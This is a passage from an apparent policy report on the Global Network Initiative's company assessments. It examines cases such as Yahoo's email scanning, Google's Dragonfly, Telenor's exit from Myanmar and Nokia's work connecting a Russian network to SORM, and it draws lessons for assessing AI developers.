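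GNI's announcement acknowledged the main gap in the assessments, which was that they could not cover how the companies responded to US national security requests. The law prohibited the companies from disclosing any information about those requests. Human Rights Watch gives a second reason for the gap, that GNI had designed its method before anyone outside knew about the NSA's programmes. Even an assessor with permission to look might not have known what to ask for.

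The assessments were also narrow in other ways. They concentrated on search, email, and photo and video sharing, the services that the companies thought posed the greatest risks. In a blog post, *Global Networking Initiative assesses Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo on compliance with privacy* (2014), a Canadian privacy lawyer welcomed the results but noted with concern that Microsoft's assessment had left out Skype's Chinese service. This omission was strange because the initiative grew out of a Chinese email case.

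Critics disagreed with GNI about who had chosen the cases. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* complains that the companies proposed the cases from a set only they knew. GNI's board had decided that the assessors would make the final choice after considering their own research and suggestions from the company and other members. Access Now also asked assessors to give more weight to cases that outsiders proposed, which implies that outsiders had proposed some. The two accounts are compatible if outsiders could suggest cases but only the companies knew about most of the government demands.

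### Legal privilege and trade secrets

Companies also withheld some information that had nothing to do with national security. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledges that companies limited the assessors' access by asserting attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of court. A company that shows the advice to an outsider may lose this protection, and a prosecutor or someone suing the company could then demand to see the advice.

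Companies therefore have a good reason to claim privilege, but privilege covers some of the most useful evidence. Lawyers usually decide how a company answers a government. An assessor may see the demand and the reply but not the memo in which a lawyer advised that the demand was unlawful, or that fighting it would cost too much. Without the memo, the assessor cannot easily tell whether the company seriously considered refusing before it gave in.

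The companies also withheld trade secrets. In *Tech Companies Pass Free Expression Stress Test, with Room for Improvement*, PEN American Center asks them not to use trade secrecy or legal privilege as an excuse for withholding information. Its complaint is stronger for trade secrets. An assessor bound by confidentiality can read them and leave them out of the report, so competitors on GNI's board never learn them. Showing privileged legal advice to an assessor, however, may be enough to waive the privilege.

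Access Now wanted assessors to have full access to data and staff as far as the law allowed, but the current Toolkit of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) still allows both grounds for withholding information. GNI lawyers also brief assessors on why privilege reasonably limits what they can see.

### Was it enough to admit the gap?

Yahoo's history supports EFF's point about candour. While Yahoo was negotiating the creation of GNI, it was also fighting the US government in the secret surveillance court over demands for its users' communications. Yahoo could not tell its GNI partners about the case, even though they were trying to work out when companies should resist governments. The government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost its appeal in August 2008, two months before GNI's launch. Most of the court papers became public only in September 2014.

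In that episode, secrecy hid a company's resistance, which complicates the suspicion that secrecy mainly protects companies that give in. An assessor who cannot see the orders cannot criticise companies for weak responses or credit them for strong ones.

EFF's argument about clandestine operations goes beyond non-disclosure orders. In late October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had tapped the links between data centres belonging to Google and Yahoo. If a company does not know about an interception, an assessor will not find it even with complete access to the company's files. At most, an assessor could have noticed that traffic on those links was unencrypted.

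GNI's reply answers the charge of concealment fairly well, because GNI disclosed the gap in the same announcement as the verdict. Access Now, however, thought the full report should have discussed the gap at much greater length. GNI also kept pressing for changes in the law. Hickok records that on 14 January 2014 it called on the US government to end the mass collection of communications metadata, protect non-Americans and support strong encryption.

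But the reply does not justify a verdict on the whole company. A financial auditor who cannot examine an important part of the accounts normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. GNI could have found the companies compliant in the cases examined and made no finding on US national security demands. Human Rights Watch read the result roughly that way. GNI's announcement instead quoted a board officer saying that internet users could "gain confidence" that the companies were protecting their rights online. An ordinary reader in January 2014 would have taken that to include protection from the NSA.

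As a partial remedy, Human Rights Watch proposed that assessors examine whether a company challenges excessive secrecy in court, protects its services by technical means and lobbies for better surveillance laws. The technical check is the best of these, because encryption limits what the company can hand over and an assessor can verify the encryption without seeing an order. Lobbying is weaker evidence, since a company can campaign for reform in public while readily complying in private.

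EFF was right that the assessments could not support a general claim about privacy, but it is less clear that this was a reason to leave GNI, which could still examine censorship demands and ordinary police requests from many countries. Resigning did not give EFF any more information about the secret orders.

### New York University's resignation

The next prominent departure, in February 2016, had more to do with GNI's own choices. New York University's business and human rights centre withdrew in the same week that GNI announced that seven telecom companies had joined as observers. The centre's directors, Sarah Labowitz and Michael Posner, had taken part in the original negotiations. They would have accepted the telecom companies as observers for 2016 but objected to fixing the terms of full membership for 2017 before GNI had dealt with its existing problems.

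*Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2016) describes those problems. Members disagreed about what to expect of a company facing a government demand. Over the previous year, the board had "retreated" from checking whether companies complied with the standard. GNI was also doing this work on an annual budget of well under $1 million. In their resignation letter, Labowitz and Posner (2016) concluded that the board and members had too little appetite to address such questions.

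The directors gave no example of the board's retreat. Five months later, the board again declared companies compliant, this time five, including Yahoo. Three months after that, the press reported that Yahoo had scanned its users' incoming email for US intelligence. The complaint looks stronger in hindsight, because GNI now asks companies not to use the word "compliance" when they announce a result. The budget is a weaker objection to the assessments, since each company pays for its own assessor. The budget matters more for the staff who have to organise the reviews and notice when something is missing.

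### How the secrecy rules have changed

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had asked the surveillance court in 2013 for permission to publish figures on the FISA orders they received. On 27 January 2014, less than three weeks after GNI's report, the Justice Department settled with them, Facebook and LinkedIn. The settlement let companies publish the number of national security letters and FISA orders in bands of 1,000, or in bands of 250 if they combined the two. A company with no orders could therefore publish the same figure as one with 200. The government began publishing its own yearly totals that June, according to ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities*.

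Congress went further in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2 June 2015, which let companies report some combined annual totals in bands as narrow as 100. The act also let the recipient of a national security letter require the government to justify the secrecy before a judge. Under later procedures, the FBI must reconsider the secrecy three years after it opens a full investigation, and again when the investigation closes. Yahoo published three national security letters in June 2016, after the FBI lifted the secrecy requirement.

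Companies have won little more in court. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. That April, Congress let the government compel more kinds of businesses to help with Section 702 surveillance, including many that merely have access to equipment used to carry or store communications. The change could well cover an AI developer that stores its users' conversations.

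These changes did not give outside assessors a right to see a current order. An assessor can now read a national security letter once the FBI lifts the ban on disclosing it, but by then the events may be several years old and outside the period under review. Companies have no comparable routine for getting the secrecy of a FISA order lifted.

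## Yahoo's email scanning and Google's censored search for China

In 2015 the US government required Yahoo to search all its customers' incoming email, and Yahoo's engineers had to write or adapt software to do it. In 2017 engineers at Google began building a search engine that would satisfy China's censors. These are the closest precedents for a government demanding that a developer alter an AI model. The board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) gave both companies favourable verdicts.

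### The scanner at Yahoo

Almost everything known about the scanner comes from anonymous sources. Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016), published on 4 October, cited two former employees and a third person. Menn's updated story, *Yahoo secretly scanned customer emails for U.S. intelligence* (2016), cited three former employees and a fourth person.

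According to Reuters's sources, Yahoo's legal team received a classified demand to search incoming mail for a set of characters on behalf of the NSA or the FBI. The sources did not know what the officials were looking for. Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its general counsel, Ron Bell, had the company's email engineers write a program that picked out messages containing the characters and stored them for officials to retrieve remotely. Reuters could not determine what Yahoo handed over, if anything.

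Mayer and Bell did not involve the security team. The team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. When Alex Stamos, the head of security, learned Mayer had authorised it, he resigned. According to the sources, he told his staff that a programming flaw could have given hackers access to the stored emails. Outsiders knew none of this when he moved to Facebook that June, and he seemed only to want a job with more impact, according to eWeek's *How Yahoo Handled Gov't Request to Spy on Email Users* (2016).

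*The New York Times* soon published a somewhat different version, also from anonymous sources, two of them government officials. According to MacRumors' summary, *Yahoo Adapted Email-Scanning Spam Filter to Satisfy 'Secret Court Order'*, investigators had learned that members of a state-sponsored terrorist group were using Yahoo's email and that each of their messages contained a distinctive signature. A judge of the secret surveillance court issued an order, and Yahoo adapted the filter it already used to catch spam, malware and child sexual abuse material. The collection had since stopped.

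In both accounts, Yahoo scanned all its users' incoming email. The accounts differ on whether its engineers wrote a new program or modified an old one. Only in the second account did a judge order this particular search, and Section 702 would not have required such an order.

Yahoo first responded that it was a law-abiding company. About twenty hours after the story appeared, it called the article "misleading" and said the scanning described "does not exist on our systems". The Intercept (2016), an investigative news site, pointed out that this denial was in the present tense. If the scanning had already stopped, the denial was accurate but did not address what Yahoo had done in 2015.

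In the same statement Yahoo said that it interpreted every request narrowly "to minimize disclosure". This could also be true. The program searched the mail of hundreds of millions of accounts, but if it worked as the sources described, it set aside only the messages that matched. An assessor checking whether Yahoo interpreted demands narrowly might therefore have given the company credit.

Yahoo's executives expected to lose in court, as Yahoo had in 2008, which gave them a serious reason to comply. Some surveillance lawyers told Reuters that Yahoo could have contested the breadth of the new demand and the need to write special software. Others thought the court could order a search for a term instead of an account. In 2016, Apple refused to write software to break into an iPhone, but Yahoo had already made its decision, and the FBI dropped the Apple case before it could set a precedent.

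After the story of Yahoo's email scanning broke, the company publicly asked the Director of National Intelligence to clarify such orders, according to Internet For Lawyers. Google said its answer to such a request would be "No way". Microsoft said it had never secretly scanned email in this way but declined to say whether it had received a request to do so.

### What the July 2016 verdict covered

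On 7 July 2016 GNI declared Yahoo and four other companies compliant with its principles. Yahoo's security team had found the email scanner fourteen months before that declaration, and Reuters reported it three months after. Yahoo also did well in an outside assessment, with the second-highest overall score in the 2015 index described in Ranking Digital Rights' *Yahoo! Inc*.

The period under review may or may not have included spring 2015, when Yahoo installed the scanner. GNI's first round covered 2011 to 2013, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, and its third covered events from July 2016, so the second covered some period in between. GNI's announcement gave no dates for the second round, but it quoted an investor member, Sara Nordbrand of the Church of Sweden, on what had happened "since GNI's assessment cycle ended in 2014". If she meant the period that the assessors had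 just reviewed, Yahoo installed the scanner after it ended. But she may have meant the first round, whose results GNI announced in January 2014. GNI later explained that assessors normally worked at roughly the end of the period under review, so for a round in 2015 and 2016, an end date in 2015 is at least as plausible.

The verdict would probably have been the same either way, because Yahoo could not legally show its assessor a classified order. GNI listed the legal limits on disclosing national security requests among its continuing challenges. Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that "we have almost no information" about how companies responded to specific requests of this kind. After the first round of assessments, it had urged that future ones examine demands for bulk data more closely, and the order to scan Yahoo's email was such a demand.

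GNI again acknowledged the blind spot, but its chair, Mark Stephens, said the assessments showed that companies with rigorous systems could respect and protect users' privacy. Yahoo had a system for handling government demands. If the reports are right, its executives used only part of it and left out the people who would have spotted the security flaw.

Yahoo's published figures did not reveal the scanning either. *Yahoo scanned users' email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (2016), from Representative Ted Lieu's office, criticizes Yahoo for leaving the program out of its transparency report. This is somewhat unfair, given the limits on reporting secret orders. But even an exact count of orders would have been little help, since an order to scan everyone's mail adds one to the total, just like an order about one person.

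### Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew, citing censorship and the hacking of activists' Gmail accounts. On 1 August 2018, The Intercept's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018) disclosed from internal documents that the company was preparing to return with a project called Dragonfly. Four people who had worked on the project later described it for The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Three were anonymous, and the fourth was Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who had since left the company.

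Dragonfly was a search app for phones. Its blacklist covered thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize". The app would link each person's searches to their phone number and track their location. Google planned to run it with a Chinese partner company, probably from data centres in Beijing or Shanghai, where the authorities could easily access the records.

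No Chinese order to build any of this has come to light. Google wanted to enter a market, and it needed Beijing's approval to launch there. Its engineers worked out for themselves much of what the government would want blocked. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) explains the method, citing two anonymous sources at Google:

1. Engineers obtained searches that people in China had typed into 265.com, a web directory owned by Google.
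2. They checked which websites Google would list for the same searches.
3. They used a tool called BeaconTower to test whether China's national firewall blocked those websites.
4. They added the blocked sites, thousands in all, to a list that the prototype used to remove results.

Dragonfly, Google's censored search project for China, is a borderline case of a state demand because Google began working to meet the government's terms in advance, without needing a list of what to censor. It already knew the terms from China's laws and firewall. An AI developer could do much the same by testing which questions a government's approved chatbots refuse to answer and training its own model to refuse them too.

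### The privacy review

Google requires its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product before launch. In January 2017, Google assigned Zunger to write Dragonfly's privacy review. He says Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. When Beaumont heard that the reviewers planned to ask whether the system would be safe from state hackers and whether users would control their own data, he answered, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The three anonymous sources supported Zunger's account of Beaumont's attitude. Beaumont did not respond to requests for comment.

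The reviewers still produced a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that Google would be expected to operate as part of China's surveillance system. They also thought it would be difficult or impossible to push back against government requests there, or even to tell users how Google might use their data. Zunger meant to present this to Google's leadership, including chief executive Sundar Pichai. The meeting was repeatedly postponed, and when it took place in June 2017, nobody notified Zunger or the security staff.

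Another Google executive, Caesar Sengupta, denied on Twitter that anyone had sidelined privacy and security. Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, adds that Sengupta had a leading role on the project and did not mention it. Zunger gave a more detailed account under his own name, but it covers only the time before he left in 2017.

### How the project ended

More than 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest after the leak. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), they asked for more transparency and for an ethics review structure that included employee representatives. Fourteen human rights groups called on Google to cancel the project.

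Pichai described Dragonfly to staff as exploratory, and in October Google wrote to the rights groups that it did not know whether it "would or could" launch such a product. In their reply, which Access Now (2018) published, the groups cited press reports of an internal memo that described the project as being in a "pretty advanced state". Google's description was partly reasonable, since Beijing had not approved the product and companies abandon many prototypes. But the description fits poorly with what Ben Gomes, the head of search, had told the team in July. He wanted an engine they could take "off the shelf" and deploy quickly, and he expected a launch within six to nine months.

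Google's privacy staff apparently did the most to stop the work. They learned from the press that engineers had been using data from 265.com without the review that company rules required, and they confronted the executives in charge. According to two sources, Google then cut off the data and moved several groups of engineers to other projects. In July 2019, Google vice president Karan Bhatia told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019).

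### What GNI did about Dragonfly

GNI had a clear standard for this case, since its members commit to human rights due diligence when they enter markets or develop new services, as Human Rights Watch (2018) reminded Pichai. According to unnamed sources in The Intercept (2018), GNI's board members quickly questioned Google's representatives in an August 2018 conference call, but the representatives disclosed little, which caused anger within GNI. The coming assessment would probably examine the plans closely, according to the same report.

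That assessment covered 1 July 2016 to 1 July 2018, according to Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group. That period included the building of the prototype and the disputed privacy review, and ended a month before the leak. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Public Assessment Report* (2023), the next period began in October 2019, three months after Bhatia's testimony. Google refused to discuss the project with GNI's board between those two periods.

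The assessor probably knew about Dragonfly from the news by the time the assessment was under way, and could have asked for Zunger's report. In April 2020 GNI announced that Google was making good-faith efforts with improvement over time. GNI's web page on the round, *2018/2019 Company Assessments*, doesn't mention Dragonfly, and neither does Google's post about its own result.

In *Respecting rights*, two Google employees, one of whom sat on GNI's board, write that senior management oversees the company's human rights commitments and that staff who protect users' rights can take problems to senior managers (Segall and Walden, 2020). Zunger had tried to do this in 2017. Google may have fixed the procedure by 2020, but readers of the verdict could not tell whether the assessor had checked.

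In GNI's defence, its verdict concerns a company's overall effort, and Google dropped the product before it could harm any Chinese user. Confidentiality was supposed to make companies candid about such episodes, but in August 2018 Google's representatives disclosed little even in private.

### Why a review of demands can miss a change to the product

In 2015, Yahoo could have given satisfactory answers to most of the questions about government demands in GNI's current process review. The demand reached the lawyers through a formal channel, and the two most relevant executives decided how to answer it. The security risk arose later, when engineers installed a program that the security team had not checked. At Google, a log of government demands might have contained nothing about Dragonfly.

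An assessor looking for changes of this kind would need engineering evidence as well as legal files.

**Code changes.** Software companies generally record every change to their code, with its date and author. Yahoo's records should have included the email engineers' work on the scanner. But if the engineers adapted the spam filter, the change might have looked like routine maintenance on a program that already scanned everyone's mail, and the assessor would have needed a technical expert to explain it.

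Google's own staff used such records. TechSpot (2019) reports that they noticed some 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December 2018 and February 2019, when the project had supposedly ended. Google called their suspicions "wholly inaccurate speculation". Engineers may also change a project's code while closing it down, so the number of changes alone does not show whether work on Dragonfly continued, but someone with permission to read the changes could have found out.

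An assessor could check approval records by comparing a list of the company's staffed and funded projects with the reviews its rules require. Google used 265.com data without a privacy review, and Yahoo's scanner had no security review. This is probably the most practical test, because the assessor can look for a missing approval without knowing what the government wanted. If secrecy law kept a project off the list, the assessor wouldn't notice a problem unless the company admitted to withholding something, as GNI's rules now require.

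Yahoo's security team initially treated the email scanner as a break-in. If the team opened an investigation, an assessor reviewing security incidents could have asked why it ended with no intruder found and no repair made.

An assessor who interviewed only the lawyers and policy staff responsible for government demands would have missed Zunger, Stamos and Yahoo's email engineers. Interviews matter most when a company avoids creating documents. Two sources said Google's executives often discussed Dragonfly only aloud and took no notes at high-level meetings. A senior security or privacy employee who leaves suddenly is an obvious person to interview, although Stamos may not have been legally free to explain why he resigned.

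All this would take more time and technical skill than reading case files. The assessor would also need access to parts of the company that GNI's process may not reach. In the 2018/19 round, outside firms got an insider's view of only "parts" of the member companies, according to Access Now's *Starting from the top*.

### Staff who went to the press

Both projects became public because people who had worked at the companies talked to reporters. Google's original whistleblower objected to "large companies and governments collaborating in the oppression of their people", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2018). Some Dragonfly staff had heard that they could lose their jobs for discussing the project with colleagues outside it. Yahoo's former employees may have risked prosecution by describing a classified demand.

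Leaks are a poor substitute for an assessment. Yahoo's scanning leaked about seventeen months after its security team found the scanner, and Dragonfly leaked more than eighteen months after it began. The leaks also left basic facts in dispute, such as what Yahoo's engineers built. A leak depends on somebody who knows about the project and objects to it. Google had briefed a few hundred people on Dragonfly. At Yahoo, only some executives, lawyers and email engineers needed to know about the scanner, and the security team found it without being told.

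The end of Dragonfly suggests that an assessor could be useful without publishing anything. Google's privacy staff had the authority to object to the use of 265.com data but didn't know about it. An assessor who noticed that the review was missing could have told them privately. Employees could also report such problems to the assessor if GNI gave them a safe and confidential way to do so. This would have helped at Google, where the secrecy was company policy, but at Yahoo an employee who told the assessor about the order would still have been disclosing classified information.

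## Telenor in Myanmar and Nokia in Russia

Google could drop Dragonfly fairly easily because it had not launched the product in China. By the time a government makes a bad demand, a mobile phone operator usually has far more to lose. It needs a licence from that government, and the police can reach its masts, data centres and local staff. Telenor, a Norwegian company majority-owned by the state, began operating in Myanmar in 2014. When the military staged a coup on 1 February 2021, Telenor had about 18 million customers and 734 employees there.

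### Shutdowns and interception

Unlike an email service, a telecom operator can switch off mobile data for a district or a whole country at a government's request. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) considers such shutdowns almost always unnecessary for the government's stated purpose. An operator can also look up whom a customer has called and where the customer's phone has been.

Many governments also require operators to install equipment for intercepting calls and messages as they happen. Under the usual European arrangement, an agency sends the operator an authorisation for a particular person. The operator's staff enter that person's number, and the network starts sending copies of the person's calls and messages to the agency, so the operator sees every request and can object.

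With direct access, officials themselves enter the phone numbers they want to monitor, without telling the operator. The only demand the operator receives is the original order to install the system, and that order may be based on a secret law or a condition of the operator's licence.

### The junta's orders

In January 2021 a consultancy, Article One, warned Telenor that demands in Myanmar had become more severe and more frequent. The demands included shutting down the internet in two states, blocking independent news sites and connecting interception equipment. The coup came before Telenor could act on the warning, according to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025). The contact point handles complaints that companies have breached the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises.

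In the first days after the coup, the authorities ordered operators to block Facebook, then Twitter and Instagram. On 6 February, they ordered a nationwide shutdown of mobile data. Telenor complied, but it told the public about the orders. It said the Facebook order had a basis in Myanmar's telecommunications law but was not necessary or proportionate, in effect applying GNI's three-part test. On 14 February it stopped publishing the orders, after learning that further disclosures could have serious consequences for its employees.

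The junta also wanted historical data about particular customers. Telenor received 9 such requests from the Myanmar authorities in 2014, 97 in 2020 and 153 in 2021. It met 94% of them in 2020 and 96% in 2021. Yet the Norwegian National Contact Point found that Telenor had complied with every request from the junta. If both are right, the six or so requests that Telenor refused in 2021 all arrived in January, before the coup. The yearly percentages barely changed, even though Telenor had stopped refusing requests.

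The number of requests was misleading too, because one request could cover several people. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported in 2025 that Telenor had given the junta data on about 1,300 customers. Telenor could have corrected that figure in the proceedings before the contact point but did not.

Telenor's manual told staff to refer unusual or dangerous government requests to a group of specialists and, if necessary, to the chief executive. This procedure may have worked as designed in the case of Zeya Thaw, a prominent opponent of the junta. A lawsuit described in SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar* alleges that the Myanmar subsidiary told headquarters it would hand over his call logs and then did so, although an internal assessment had concluded that compliance would infringe his human rights. The military arrested him shortly afterwards and later executed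 him.

SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, supports the plaintiffs. No court has ruled on their claims. The contact point did not decide whether Telenor's data led to harm in any individual case, though it thought the data could have contributed. If the allegation is true, Telenor's staff recognised the danger, escalated the request and complied anyway, so an assessor who checked only whether they had followed the manual might have found nothing wrong.

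### The equipment Telenor did not turn on

Telenor did resist one of the junta's demands. It had already bought, installed and tested the interception equipment the authorities required, and the equipment was ready for use. After the coup, the military pressed the company to activate it. Telenor says it never activated the equipment, and that this protected its customers until it left Myanmar.

Telenor had a legal reason to refuse to turn on the equipment. EU sanctions, which Norway had adopted in 2018, prohibited the software updates it needed. No comparable sanction covered historical data, and Telenor complied with every demand for it. This suggests that a legal prohibition at home may have done more to protect customers than the company's own human rights policy. Even so, Telenor has admitted that it would probably have turned the equipment on if the military had threatened its employees.

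It is also unclear whether Telenor should have installed the equipment at all. Norway's foreign ministry and two campaign groups reported the company to the police over possible sanctions breaches. The Norwegian security police saw no reasonable basis for an investigation, but the national prosecuting authority sent the case back for more work.

### The sale

Telenor concluded that it could not stay in Myanmar without activating the equipment. It considered returning its licence, switching off the network or selling the business. It chose to sell, partly to keep customers connected and partly because selling to M1 Group, a Lebanese company, would keep an operator independent of the military. Telenor announced the $105 million deal on 8 July 2021.

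By November it was publicly known that the junta would insist on a local majority owner. M1's eventual partner was Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate with close ties to the military. Telenor's main human rights argument for selling no longer held, but the company still completed the sale on 25 March 2022. The new owners received the customer data and the interception equipment.

Telenor says it could not delete the data first. The data centre was in an area under martial law, and employees caught deleting records could have faced execution without trial. The work would also have taken long enough for the military to notice. If this is accurate, nobody could reasonably have asked the staff to delete the data.

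Telenor's other choices are harder to defend. It updated a human rights impact assessment in November 2021, but the update covered abandoning the business and insolvency, not the sale it had already agreed to. Its contract with M1 required no human rights policies or procedures. M1 said orally, but not in writing, that it aimed to continue Telenor's human rights work.

### The complaint and its outcome

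SOMO complained to the contact point on behalf of 474 Myanmar organisations on 27 July 2021, while there was still time to change the sale. Telenor asked to postpone mediation for the safety of its staff, and the first session took place in June 2022, after the sale. *Myanmar citizen files data protection complaint against Telenor* (Wilde-Ramsing, 2022) describes how a Myanmar customer also tried to stop the transfer of data by complaining to Norway's data protection authority about six weeks before the sale closed.

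The mediation produced a Telenor-funded study of the digital risks facing people in Myanmar. The two sides also agreed to explore a fund to help users protect themselves. The complainants asked Telenor for $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, to pay for safer communications, emergency grants and education. Telenor wanted to limit the fund to raising awareness of digital risks. The talks ended in 2024 without a full agreement.

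In December 2025 the contact point found that Telenor's human rights due diligence had not matched the severity of the risks. It accepted that protecting employees was a core duty, but objected that Telenor had put employees first as a general rule, without weighing the danger to them against the danger to customers case by case. It also found no sign that Telenor had helped customers at particular risk to protect themselves. Telenor (2025) disagreed with several of the conclusions and said it had acted under pressure from the regime and international sanctions.

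The contact point could not test Telenor's main defence because it does not accept evidence that it cannot share with the complainants, and Telenor considered its security assessments too dangerous to share. A GNI assessor bound by confidentiality might have been able to read them. The contact point, which published a detailed criticism, may therefore have had less access to evidence than GNI, which published almost nothing about the case.

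The contact point's findings are not binding. In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, sued Telenor for damages on behalf of customers whose data the company had shared. In September a Norwegian court allowed the case to proceed as a class action that includes all such customers unless they opt out. Telenor appealed in October, according to SOMO.

### What GNI said about Telenor

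The period covered by Telenor's 2021/22 assessment included the coup, eight months of military rule and the announcement of the sale. GNI's board began its review meetings in May 2022, after the sale had closed, and gave Telenor the same favourable verdict as the other ten companies.

In its published account of the assessment, the Global Network Initiative lists Telenor Myanmar among Telenor's subsidiaries but does not discuss the coup, the data handovers or the sale. It describes the manual, the escalation procedure and the annual reports on government requests, but does not mention that Telenor had stopped publishing the junta's orders. The assessors praised the company for working with others on difficult human rights problems.

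Some of the advice probably drew on Telenor's experience in Myanmar. The assessors suggested that Telenor encourage discussion of responsible exits from conflict areas and of how European sanctions affect rights abroad. The board discussed how to track objectionable requests that do not follow normal procedure. Its members may have examined Myanmar closely in private, since they based their verdict partly on seven unnamed or unpublished cases. But customers in Myanmar could not learn from the published account that Telenor had started to comply with every request.

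### Nokia and Russia's interception system

Russian law requires operators to connect their networks to SORM, a system that lets the security service, the FSB, intercept calls and internet traffic. FSB officers need a court's permission but do not have to show it to the operator. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's interception rules violated the right to privacy. The rules prohibited logging interceptions, so Russia's own supervisors could not discover unauthorised ones, and an outside assessor could not have done so either.

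Nokia, a Finnish maker of network equipment, was a major supplier to MTS, Russia's largest mobile operator. In March 2022 *The New York Times* reported on leaked Nokia documents from 2008 to 2017. The documents showed that for more than five years the company had provided equipment and services to link the MTS network to SORM. Nokia's staff helped plan the connection and fix problems with it, but other companies made the interception equipment itself.

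Nokia replied that it did not make, install or service SORM equipment. It said Russian law required its products to be able to connect to the system, that other countries had similar requirements, and that it could not control or access interception on its customers' networks. Most of this is compatible with the newspaper's account, because Nokia built and maintained the connection to SORM while other companies built the SORM equipment itself. Nokia did lack control over interception, but that was also a reason to be careful about making the connection.

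Nokia's 2021/22 assessment was badly timed to examine any of this. The leaked documents ended two years before the assessment period began, and the newspaper story appeared five months after it closed. GNI's public account of the assessment does not mention Russia, but it does set out Nokia's rules on interception. Nokia supplies interception functions only if they follow recognised international standards and the customer may have a legal duty to provide them. It refuses to work on "active" surveillance technology, such as systems that store or analyse intercepted communications.

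MTS plainly had a legal duty, but it is less clear whether the work met Nokia's condition about standards, because SORM follows Russian specifications that give the FSB direct control. During its review, GNI's board noted that outsiders needed to better understand how passive and active interception differ. Although the difference helps engineers decide what to build, it matters little to people whose calls the FSB recorded.

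### Checking the customer before the sale

Equipment makers rarely receive government demands themselves, so the Global Network Initiative suggests case studies on how the company vetted a customer before a sale, especially a government, or on a product's risks. If the company also runs a customer's network, a case study can examine how its staff carry out the government requests that the customer receives.

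Nokia checks for human rights risks before it approves a sale. Staff must supply information about the customer, the country and the product, and the head of human rights or a company lawyer leads the review. The hardest cases go to a panel or to a council that includes senior executives. The reviewers do not consider how much the sale would earn. Nokia's assessors praised the process but recommended that the company review a selection of its past decisions at least once a year.

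That recommendation addresses the main weakness of checking only before a sale, since the equipment stays in use for years while the government changes. Nokia's work for MTS continued through Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Another recommendation from the round was that companies monitor the safeguards in their contracts after delivery. This is sensible, but a supplier that cannot see how a customer uses interception will struggle to do it.

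### A model on a government's own computers

An AI developer that gives a government a model to run on the government's own systems, including classified military ones, is in much the same position as Nokia. Once the government has the model, it does not have to ask the developer each time it wants to analyse someone's messages. The developer may have no record of those uses, and an assessor would learn little from a log of government demands.

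GNI's rules for equipment makers would give the assessor a better starting point. The assessor could examine who approved the deal, what the developer knew about the customer and which uses the contract prohibited. If the developer's engineers helped operate the model, the rule about running a customer's network would also apply, and the assessor could ask what those engineers had agreed to do.

The comparison fails because a general-purpose model's uses are harder to predict. An interception port has a narrow purpose, so Nokia could predict fairly well what the FSB would do with it. A general-purpose model can both translate documents and rank dissidents, so a check before the sale cannot cover every use. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, and an assessor can test those refusals before delivery. But a government that holds the weights may be able to retrain the model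 to remove the refusals.

The assessor would therefore need to know whether the government could alter the model, whether anyone kept logs, and whether the developer could stop supplying updates. Updates give a developer some continuing influence because models go out of date much faster than telephone networks.

### Leaving the country

By leaving Myanmar, Telenor ended its own involvement but left its customers less protected. The junta gained a friendlier network owner, the customer data, and the interception equipment that Telenor had refused to turn on. By 2024, the study that Telenor funded advised people to assume that interception was active on all four of Myanmar's mobile networks.

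Nokia announced in April 2022 that it would leave Russia. Its departure could deprive operators of new equipment and eventually of repairs, but the existing connection to SORM did not depend on Nokia staying. The company also sought export licences to keep supporting its customers' networks during the withdrawal. Cutting off support at once would have put pressure on the operators, but it could also have disrupted phone service for ordinary Russians.

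Leaving can still be the right decision, because a company that stays may have to take part in further abuses. The Global Network Initiative considers leaving a reasonable option but warns that users become more vulnerable when responsible companies avoid difficult countries. The effects of leaving depend largely on what the company leaves behind. A developer that runs its model on computers abroad can cut off a country without giving that country's government the users' conversations. But if the developer has already handed over the model's weights, it can withdraw only its future help.

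Telenor drew up its exit plans only after the coup. It later said in its own review that it was unclear whether earlier planning would have made a difference. The Norwegian National Contact Point thought it would have, because Telenor could have looked for ways to store less data, warned customers about surveillance and prepared to evacuate staff while it was still safe. An assessor can ask for an exit plan before a crisis and check which records the company would delete, who could delete them from outside the country and what a buyer would receive.

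## Public scorecards and legally required audits of platforms

A company chooses whether to join the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which assessor to hire and which non-public facts to keep out of the published summary. Two other kinds of review remove some of those choices. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a non-profit research group, scores companies on what they publish, whether or not they want a score. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year. Breaking the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

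| | GNI assessment | RDR score | Digital Services Act audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a company needs a review | The company, by joining | RDR | The EU, once a service has 45 million monthly users there |
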